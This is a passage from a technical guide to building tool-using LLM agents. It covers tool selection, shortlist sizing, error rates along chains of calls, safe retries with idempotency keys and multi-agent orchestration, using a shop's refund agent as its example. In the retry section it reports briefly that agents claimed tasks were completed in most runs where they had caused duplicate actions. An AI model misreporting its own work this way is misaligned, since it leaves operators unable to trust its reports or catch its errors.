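S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with few skills, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92 and γ was 1.72. The fitted curve falls smoothly, from about 90% accuracy at 20 skills to 72% at 50 and 45% at 100, although Li describes the result as a sharp drop beyond a threshold. The curve doesn't show a number of skills that a designer can safely build up to.

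The models Li tested may have been correct only about 20% of the time on the full set of 200 skills because they could not tell similar skills apart, even though Li wrote each task to fit only one skill. The set had five variants in each of 40 categories, such as five ways to summarise a text. A model that always found the right category and then picked one of its five variants at random would also be correct 20% of the time.

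A second experiment by Li directly tested the effect of similarity between skills. Both models were always correct with 20 unrelated skills, but accuracy was 18 to 30% lower when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones.

The results for named requests in Gillespie and Perry's experiment support the same conclusion. The models had the definitions of all 584 tools in their context and still scored above 90% when the request made clear which tool it needed, so a long list alone didn't make them fail. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of earth-science tasks, agents with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than agents with six and used 19% more tokens. But scores didn't fall steadily as the list grew, which they would have done if only the number of tools mattered.

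There is some evidence against this. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant tools to maths problems and varied how closely they resembled the right ones. Closer resemblance hurt Qwen2.5-7B more and Llama 3-8B less, and made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini. Adding five irrelevant tools barely reduced newer models' performance, but this is weak evidence that they choose tools well. GPT-5 called a tool in only about 5% of the problems and solved nearly all the rest on its own.

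For an agent with a few dozen tools, similarity between tools probably causes more of the errors than the number of tools does. The number affects cost and delay more directly, and eventually the definitions no longer fit in the context window. In practice the two grow together, because developers tend to add overlapping tools, such as a second way to look up a customer, long before they run out of distinct functions to add. The most direct test used GPT-4o models and invented skills, so designers shouldn't treat its figures as limits for current models.

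### Removing, merging and describing tools

The easiest remedy is to remove tools, which also takes away access the agent may not need. A few kinds of request often make up most of the work. When Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud sorted the requests in one production record into 224 kinds, the ten most common accounted for 80% of the traffic. A developer can look for tools the agent has rarely needed, remove them, and let staff handle the requests that require them.

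The next step is to merge tools that overlap. If `find_order`, `track_parcel` and `find_return` each return part of the same record, one tool can return the whole record. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) describes ToolScope, a system that merges overlapping tools automatically, but with 30 tools a developer can find the overlaps by reading the list. Merged tools should all have the same kind of effect. A `manage_order` tool that looks up, cancels and refunds orders would shorten the list, but the model would still have to choose between those actions when it filled in the arguments. The harness also couldn't withhold refunds without withholding lookups.

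The remaining tools need names and descriptions that set them apart. Li suggests replacing a description like "process data" with one like "compute rolling 7-day average". Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, identify five things that a good description covers:

- when to use the tool, when not to, and how it differs from similar tools
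- which of its inputs must come from another tool
- what it returns
- which formats and values it accepts
- which parameters belong together or exclude each other

Among 4,585 tool descriptions, written mostly for human developers, fewer than 12% covered any one of these points. In one example, an agent looking for the year Newton's law of gravitation was published passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" to a tool that looks up publication years. Once the description specified a full title, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got an answer.

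Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write such descriptions. With them, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of multi-step tasks, up from 33.5% with the original descriptions. Its completion rate on single-step tasks rose less, from 59.2% to 60.7%. When the researchers added up to 150 other tools, the new descriptions prevented about 29% of the resulting drop in performance. Stronger models gained less on another benchmark, with increases of 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generated descriptions may also include restrictions that the tool doesn't have, so a developer should check them against the tool's code.

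Gillespie and Perry found that adding examples and fuller descriptions improved the choice among individual tools by less than one point. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues also counted calls that failed because of their arguments, as in the Newton example. Better descriptions may therefore help an agent use a tool correctly more than they help it find the tool.

The wording of tool descriptions matters most when two tools do the same thing. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Servers whose descriptions met its quality standard were up to 260% more likely to be selected when equivalent servers were available. A developer who connects tools from several suppliers should therefore rewrite the descriptions, or the agent may choose whichever tool has the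 best-written one.

### How long a shortlist should be

When many distinct tools remain, the harness can shortlist them for each request. Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud combined embeddings with keyword search to select 15 tools from 3,616, and the model then chose the right one 81.6% of the time. In a separate comparison, putting a shortlist of 15 tools in the agent's context instead of all 372 cut the average time to choose a tool from 56 seconds to 6, and the tokens from about 506,000 to 21,000.

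The method used to search for tools has to suit the tool catalogue. In the Alibaba Cloud catalogue, adding keyword search to embeddings raised the share of shortlists that contained the right tool from 83.1% to 98.2%, because many tools have distinctive product names. At Superhuman, where many tools share the same vocabulary, using a keyword-only shortlist scored about nine points lower than using no shortlist.

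The usual way to judge a shortlist is to count how often it contains the right tool. But this share can only rise as the list gets longer, and it reaches 100% when the list contains every tool. Repantis and colleagues therefore compare it with chance. If there are N tools, of which R suit the request, a random selection of K tools contains at least one suitable tool with probability

P(random) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

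where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Their measure, *bits over random*, is log₂(P(observed) / P(random)), where P(observed) is the share of real shortlists that contain a suitable tool. Each extra bit means that the shortlist is twice as good relative to chance. In their example with 58 tools, of which four suit the request, five random tools include a suitable one 31% of the time, and twenty include one 83% of the time. Even a perfect search can therefore earn only 1.7 bits with a shortlist of five and 0.3 bits with a shortlist of twenty. A list of all 58 earns none.

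When only one tool is right, P(random) is simply K/N, so doubling the length of the list costs one bit unless the search also succeeds more often. The Alibaba Cloud results show what this means in practice. The first four columns below follow from the study's figures for its 3,616 tools, and the last applies the formula to them:

| Tools on the shortlist | Shortlist contains the right tool | Model then picks it | Both | Bits over random |
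|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% | 9.3 |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 6.2 |

The shortlist of 50 contains the right tool most often, but overall accuracy is lower than with the shortlist of 15. The 35 extra tools add the right one in only 0.6% of cases, and they make the model slightly worse at choosing in all the others. The loss of 1.7 bits indicates that almost all of the added tools are irrelevant.

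Designers can't use the measure to choose the length of the list, because the shortlist of five scores the most bits but has the lowest overall accuracy. It leaves out the right tool too often. Repantis and colleagues found something similar when they trained a program to vary the length for each request, with a reward based on the measure. The program showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 2.2 tools out of 370. When the right tool was on the list, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. But the fixed list contained the right tool more often and was slightly more accurate overall, at 73.3% against 71.7%, a difference of about two of the 120 test requests. A designer should try several lengths and keep the one with the best result in the "both" column. A score of zero bits is fine in a small system, since an agent that gets all eight of its tools every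 time doesn't need a shortlist.

Shortlists can also leave out tools that the agent needs. *TRACER* (2026) reports that showing only five of 128 tools improved selection for three of four models, by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full set on a banking benchmark. Shortlists are especially likely to miss tools for tasks with several steps, because a request usually describes the goal and not the steps before it. When a task at Alibaba Cloud depended on earlier operations, such as creating a network before a load balancer, searching 3,616 tools by similarity found all the required tools only 24.5% of the time. Li and colleagues solved this by working out the dependencies in advance and adding the missing tools to the list. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) instead has the agent search again whenever it finds it lacks a capability.

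A small system can use the state of the task to choose which tools to show the agent, instead of searching for them. For example, the harness can leave `issue_refund` out of the context until `find_order` has returned an order. *ToolMenuBench* points out that a tool the agent could call at a given step may still be useless for its goal, so this filter can leave irrelevant tools in the context.

### Splitting the agent

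If one agent still has too many tools, the shop can divide them by area of work among several agents. This replaces one large choice with two smaller ones, but a mistake in the first choice is hard to undo. In Li's experiments with 60 to 120 skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. At Superhuman, the same two-stage approach scored 47.9%, compared with 42.1% for the full list and 52.5% for a simple shortlist. The first stage included a correct group for only 83% of requests, and the second stage couldn't correct the others.

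The difference probably arises because Li always grouped similar skills together and gave different groups little in common, whereas a real catalogue has writing tools in the email pack and email tools in the project tracker. Splitting works best when it is obvious which agent should handle a request before any model reads it, for instance because sales enquiries arrive at a different address. Separate agents also have drawbacks when they must share work.

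### The refund agent with 8 tools and with 30

Suppose the shop first adds three tools to the original five: `track_parcel`, `find_policy` and `add_case_note`. At 200 to 950 tokens per definition, the eight tools take up 1,600 to 7,600 tokens in each model call. A run with five calls sends the model 8,000 to 38,000 tokens of definitions, which the shop can afford. The tools have distinct functions, except that `track_parcel` partly overlaps with the delivery status in `find_order`. The shop can fix that by adding a sentence to both tools' descriptions, and it doesn't need a shortlist or a second agent.

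A few months later, other departments add seven sales tools, six returns tools and nine marketing tools, which makes 30. The definitions now take up between 30,000 and 142,500 tokens in a run of five calls, even if the customer only wants to report a broken lamp. The new overlaps are a bigger problem:

| A customer writes | Tools that seem to fit | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I want my money back" | `issue_refund`, `issue_store_credit`, `create_return`, `cancel_order` | State in each description when to use it and when not to |
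| "Where is my replacement?" | `find_order`, `track_parcel`, `find_return` | Merge them into `find_order` |
| "Does the lamp come in blue?" | `search_products`, `search_everything` | Remove `search_everything` |
| "Stop sending me offers" | `unsubscribe_customer`, `send_reply`, `edit_mailing_list` | Keep only `unsubscribe_customer` and `send_reply` |

Eight of the nine marketing tools aren't needed to answer customers' emails, so the shop removes them and keeps `unsubscribe_customer`. Merging the three lookup tools into one reduces the count by two more, and removing `search_everything` leaves 19 tools. The harness can then withhold the tools that pay money or create returns until `find_order` has found an order that belongs to the sender. If sales enquiries have their own address, the six remaining sales tools can go to a separate agent without any model having to sort the emails. That leaves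 13 tools for refunds and returns.

Before each addition, the shop can run the same few hundred old emails with the current tools and with the proposed ones, and count how often the agent chooses the wrong tool. The test should include the old refund cases even when the new tools are only for returns, because the agent may start choosing a new tool for requests it used to handle correctly with an old one. If the harness uses a shortlist, the shop should also record whether it contained the right tool. If the right tool was missing, the developer should improve the search. If it was listed but the agent chose another, the developer should look for two descriptions that are too alike.

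## Estimating and reducing errors along a chain of tool calls

Most tasks take several tool calls, and a mistake in one can cause errors in later ones. The refund agent usually makes four calls, and it can misread the email, find the wrong order, refund the wrong item or tell the customer the wrong amount. Before building a longer chain, a designer can estimate how often it will fail.

### A simple model of the chain

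Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and success at one step doesn't depend on success at any other. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

P(chain) = pⁿ

If each step in a six-step chain succeeds 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 89% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. When errors are rare, the chain's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate of one step, or about 12% for six steps that each fail 2% of the time.

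A check after each step can raise the step's success rate, p. If the check catches and repairs 80% of errors, a step that used to fail 2% of the time fails 0.4% of the time. A chain of six such steps succeeds about 98% of the time.

| Success of each step | 4 steps | 6 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 36% |
| 98% | 92% | 89% | 67% |
| 98%, with a check that repairs 80% of errors | 98% | 98% | 92% |

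By this estimate, six checked steps are more reliable than two unchecked ones (96%), so adding good checks can help more than shortening the chain. This holds only if the checks repair errors. If they only detect errors and send the case to staff, the agent completes no more cases than before, but fewer mistakes reach customers.

### Where the model goes wrong

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If six steps each succeed 98% of the time, the success rate of the whole chain could range from 88%, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 98%, if all six steps fail in the same runs, perhaps because 2% of emails are too muddled for any step to work. The estimate of 89% is near the bottom of this range.

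If the shop estimates p by testing each step by itself, the chain's success rate can also be lower than pⁿ, because later steps in a real run have a longer context and may start from a wrong result. The rate can also be higher than pⁿ, because an agent can notice that it has opened the wrong order and look up the right one, and some errors, such as an unnecessary second lookup, don't matter.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple model directly. It gave 19 LLMs tasks in simulated online services, either as single subtasks or as chains of up to 20. The LLMs completed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying the subtask success rates for each LLM and service gave a predicted completion rate of 41% for the longest chains, but the observed rate was 74%. These figures exclude two services in which no LLM completed the longest chain. Including them lowers the observed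 rate to 61%.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A run had to get the last subtask right, along with any earlier results it depended on, but it could skip other work. Half of the successful runs on the longest chains made 14 tool calls or fewer. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlated errors, because a model that can handle a service's early subtasks can usually handle the later ones. The experiment is good evidence that pⁿ is too pessimistic for these agents, but it doesn't show how much of the gap each cause explains. A designer can use the formula for a first estimate and then measure whole runs.

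In 77% of the failed runs on the longest chains, the agent left the service's records in the right state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two services, so the problem may be specific to certain tasks. The refund agent would make the same kind of mistake if it paid back €40 but told the customer to expect €80.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

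Researchers who test code generators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This metric is useful when automatic tests can identify a successful attempt. In 2024, *τ-bench* introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for work that requires consistency, such as customer service.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the usual estimates are

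pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. *WRIT* (2026) uses the first formula and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) the second. Suppose the refund agent handles an email correctly in eight of ten runs. There are 210 ways to choose four of those runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. Every choice of four contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. A benchmark averages these values over all its tasks.

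Current models still differ greatly in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. The last column divides pass^20 by the average success rate, a measure of robustness that *SEATauBench* (2026) proposes:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 | Ratio |
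|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. The actual share was higher because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which a shop could identify and send to staff. Qwen3.8-27B is harder to deploy this way because it succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%.

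Wan and colleagues found a similar difference across their 19 models. The share of tasks that a model completed at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85% to 92%, but the share it completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The first figure is of little use to the shop because it can't make five attempts at a refund and keep only the correct one.

Models are also not fully consistent in technical work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^3 of six models, at 78.8%. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which all three attempts were correct.

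### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency, they compared the outcomes, the mix and order of actions, and the cost across repeated runs. To measure predictability, they also tested whether an agent's stated confidence was higher when it succeeded than when it failed.

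The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each made five runs on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the period, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but their outcomes still varied from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

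The study by Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and it predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It found that most models did almost as well when 20% of calls were liable to fail. Li, Ko and colleagues classified 96% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs as tool-use failures, in which the agent didn't recover from an error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition. These findings can both be true, because the 96% is a share of failed runs and doesn't show how often the agent recovered. It also includes problems that the agent's own earlier calls may have caused.

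### When every tool is correct and the answer is wrong

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, tested agents on questions about a batch of eight welding cycles, such as which cycle was the first in the list where the welding tool was no longer new. The agents' tools ran an existing program that classifies the welding tool's wear from sensor recordings. The researchers computed the correct answers by running the same program from a script, so a wrong answer had to come from how the agent used its tools.

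The tools were *stateful*, meaning the result of a call depended on earlier calls. The agent first called `load_cycle`, and `classify` then classified the most recently loaded cycle. With a *stateless* interface, the agent would name the cycle in every call.

Three Claude models answered all 18 of their questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 answered seven correctly (39%). The researchers then repeated part of the test with 72 attempts and traced the causes of all 15 failures. In ten, the agent never read the value that determined the answer. In four, it had the value but gave the wrong answer, and in one, it invented inputs for a tool that takes none.

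In nine of the 15 failures, GPT-4.1 or its smaller version loaded all eight cycles in a row before reading any of them, so every reading described the last one. The model then answered with the first cycle on the list. When the researchers allowed only one tool call per turn, GPT-4.1's score rose from 25 out of 60 to 60 out of 60.

This strongly suggests that the interface caused many of the errors, but Ajenifujah and colleagues haven't yet tested a stateless version. The Claude models handled the stateful tools well, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. Still, a designer can usually avoid the risk by including the identifier in every call, as the refund agent's `issue_refund` already does. If the shop replaced `issue_refund` with `select_order` and a refund tool that acts on the selected order, a model that selected order 5182 and then 5190 could mistakenly refund 5190 instead of 5182.

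### Catching errors before the next step

A *typed input* must match a form the developer has declared. For example, `issue_refund` might accept only a whole number for the order, an item on that order and one of four reasons. If the model enters "the lamp order" instead of a number, the harness can reject the call and return an error that names the faulty field. The model can then correct the call on its next pass through the loop.

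Typed inputs can't catch a valid but wrong order number, but the shop's existing check that the order belongs to the sender catches many of these errors. After `issue_refund` runs, code can also check that the payment record shows the right item and amount before the agent replies. Where code can't judge a result, another model or an orchestrator may be able to.

Error messages help only while they remain in the context, and some harnesses remove old tool results to save space. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tested this practice with two small Qwen models that searched for documents. When error messages were removed along with the other old results, instead of being kept, the error rate for opening pages rose from 18.6% to 22.6% with one model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with the other. Replacing exact web addresses with page titles also increased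 errors, which is another reason to pass identifiers such as 5182 from step to step.

A time limit stops a tool that never replies from holding up the whole run, but a timeout doesn't show whether the tool did nothing, is still working or has finished. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) treats information about a call's state, effects and options for recovery as part of the tool's interface, because the agent may have no other way to learn what happened. An agent that keeps getting errors may turn to a more powerful tool, so it also matters which tools it can access.

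### Choosing a remedy for each fault

Many systems respond to every fault in the same way, by retrying or starting over with a new plan. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared these approaches with targeted recovery, which first identifies the kind of fault. In tests on 100 simulated tasks at several fault rates, targeted recovery completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for starting over with a new plan.

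The advantage was larger in runs where a fault actually occurred, and it depended on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Targeted remedy | Success with retries only | Success with targeted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool times out | Retry after a pause or use an equivalent tool | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Tool's data format has changed | Repair the arguments | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Response is incomplete | Request a corrected result or use another tool | 59.0% | 89.7% |
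| Information is out of date | Fetch it again | 73.1% | 100% |
| Two sources disagree | Check an independent source | 85.7% | 100% |

With only one recovery attempt per run, targeted recovery succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, all three methods succeeded more than 99% of the time. Identifying the fault therefore helps most when the system can make only a few attempts.

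None of these methods can respond to a wrong result that looks normal. When the researchers made tools return plausible but false results, systems without a verifier gave a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of runs. Using a verifier reduced this to zero and added about one extra check per run.

The main experiment used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the remedies, so real gains may be much smaller. In a check with a live model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs. The simulated tools only looked up information or did calculations, so a repeated call could waste time but couldn't cause a duplicate payment.

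### How a careless retry pays a refund twice

Suppose order 5182 contained two lamps at €40 each, and one arrived broken. The agent calls `issue_refund`, the payment provider returns €40, and the network loses the provider's reply. If the harness treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again, the customer gets another €40. The tool's upper limit doesn't prevent the second refund, because the customer paid €80.

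If code checks the payment record before retrying, it will find the first refund. But the check fails if the first request is only delayed:

| Time | What happens | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness requests a refund of €40 | €0 |
| 30 seconds | The request times out | €0 |
| 35 seconds | Code checks the payment record and finds no refund | €0 |
| 36 seconds | The harness sends a new request, and the provider pays it | €40 |
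| 90 seconds | The provider processes the original request | €80 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request takes effect, the records look the same as if the network had lost it, so an agent that eventually resends lost requests will also resend some delayed ones.

Li tested nine recent models in a simulation with email, social media, billing and other services. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Waiting two minutes before checking almost eliminated duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in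 16% of runs.

The more dependable remedy is to make the operation *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as "refunded" is naturally idempotent. Paying €40 isn't, but a payment provider can make it idempotent by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the harness attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result without paying again.

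When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Refunds in the simulation were already safe to repeat, so the drop came from other actions, such as emails and posts. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

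The harness should therefore create and store the key, so that the model can't change it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) provides another reason for this. It tested models with a timed-out request, the request's valid key and a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose the valid key every time.

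Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the provider guarantees that reusing the same key will prevent a second effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Providers may keep keys for only a limited time, so a retry the next day may need evidence of this kind about the first attempt.

Some software libraries retry failed requests without the model's involvement. When Li simulated this, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn off automatic retries for any action that lacks a key. It also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

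### Recovery rules for the refund agent

The shop can now replace its earlier rule that any lookup error ends the run with a separate rule for each fault:

| What goes wrong | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| `read_email` or `find_order` times out | Retries twice, with a longer pause each time, then calls `hand_to_staff` |
| `find_order` finds no order | Returns the error to the model, which can look for another order number in the email |
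| The model passes an invalid input to `issue_refund` | Rejects the call and names the faulty field |
| `issue_refund` times out | Retries up to three times with the same key, then calls `hand_to_staff` |
| `send_reply` times out | Calls `hand_to_staff`, unless the email service accepts a key |

The shop can test these rules with simulated tools that fail on purpose. One test should include a payment that goes through a minute after the request times out. If no payment ever went through after a timeout, the tests would not reveal the double refund.

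## Deciding whether to add an orchestrator and sub-agents

If one agent still makes too many mistakes, a developer can add others, either to attempt the same task or to do parts of it assigned by an orchestrator. Each added agent makes more model calls, which can improve the results even if the agents never communicate. A fair test therefore compares a multi-agent system with a single agent that is allowed the same number of model calls.

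### Four ways to connect agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four arrangements of several agents:

- **Independent:** The agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** An orchestrator hands out parts of the task, checks the results and may assign more work.
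- **Decentralised:** The agents have no orchestrator and debate with each other in rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator directs the work, but the sub-agents also send each other some messages.

A sub-agent doesn't have the whole history of the task, so details can get lost when one agent condenses its context into a message for another. Suppose the shop splits the refund agent in two. The first agent reads the email and finds the order, and the second decides on the refund and writes the reply. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and so did the previous one. The first agent passes on "order 5182, lamp, damaged on arrival". That is enough to pay the refund, but the reply may suggest ordering the same lamp again. A longer message would use more tokens, and the first agent would still have to guess which details the second will need.

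Agents can also fail to pass on information they have. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested eight models on a task where sharing information carried no penalty and every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task itself. These models are old, but the result is a reason to specify what each message must contain.

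### The same budget on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested the five designs on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, up from 180, and the work has also appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Every design had the same prompts and tools, and the same limit on total iterations, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

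| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
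| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The financial tasks divide naturally. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't get far enough into any of them. In a centralised team, one agent looked at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

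In PlanCraft, agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, and the steps depend on each other. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages about the other two agents' work used up the budget.

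On average across all the benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took 27.7 turns per task and the single agents 7.2. The small differences in the table are uncertain, especially for software repair and command-line tasks, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The differences for financial analysis and planning are much too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

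### The 45% threshold and the error multipliers

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from a model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. According to this formula, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Some such effect is likely, because a high score leaves less room for improvement. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold predicted the outcome for about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

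The threshold's exact position is much less certain. It depends on the ratio of two coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236. The first, for the number of agents, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Two results in the table are also exceptions to the threshold. Decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where the baseline was 62.9%, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where it was 34.4%. A high single-agent score is a reason to doubt that more agents will help, but 45% isn't a dependable cut-off.

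The formula explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only model ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula did better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so a designer with a different kind of task still needs to run a trial.

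Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that centralised coordination limits this to 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates, based on the tokens in execution traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

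The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A single agent using a current model can do more of these tasks, which leaves less room for teams of agents to improve on its results, but current models may also coordinate better. The contrast between divisible and sequential tasks is more likely to hold for newer models than any of the percentages.

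### Comparisons with equal thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

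where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages itself and then answer from them. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than that of an agent with only the messages.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. If a sub-agent searches the web and finds a new document, we can't use the inequality to judge whether the search was worthwhile.

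Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts. They set an equal limit on thinking tokens, which a model generates as intermediate reasoning before it answers. A single agent had the whole allowance, and each of five multi-agent designs divided it among its agents. In the sequential design, a planner broke the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. In the debate design, two agents answered and criticised each other's answers, and another call produced the final answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions:

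| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The multi-agent designs clearly beat the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, the single agent was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate often scored higher than the single agent on the harder questions, for instance 47.0% against 41.9% with 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so part of debate's lead may have come from thinking tokens that the single agent had left unused.

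A sequential team also did better than a single agent when the context was badly corrupted. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, the team was ahead when the researchers masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the single agent was ahead when they did this to only 30%. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what builds up in a real agent's context, reduced the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

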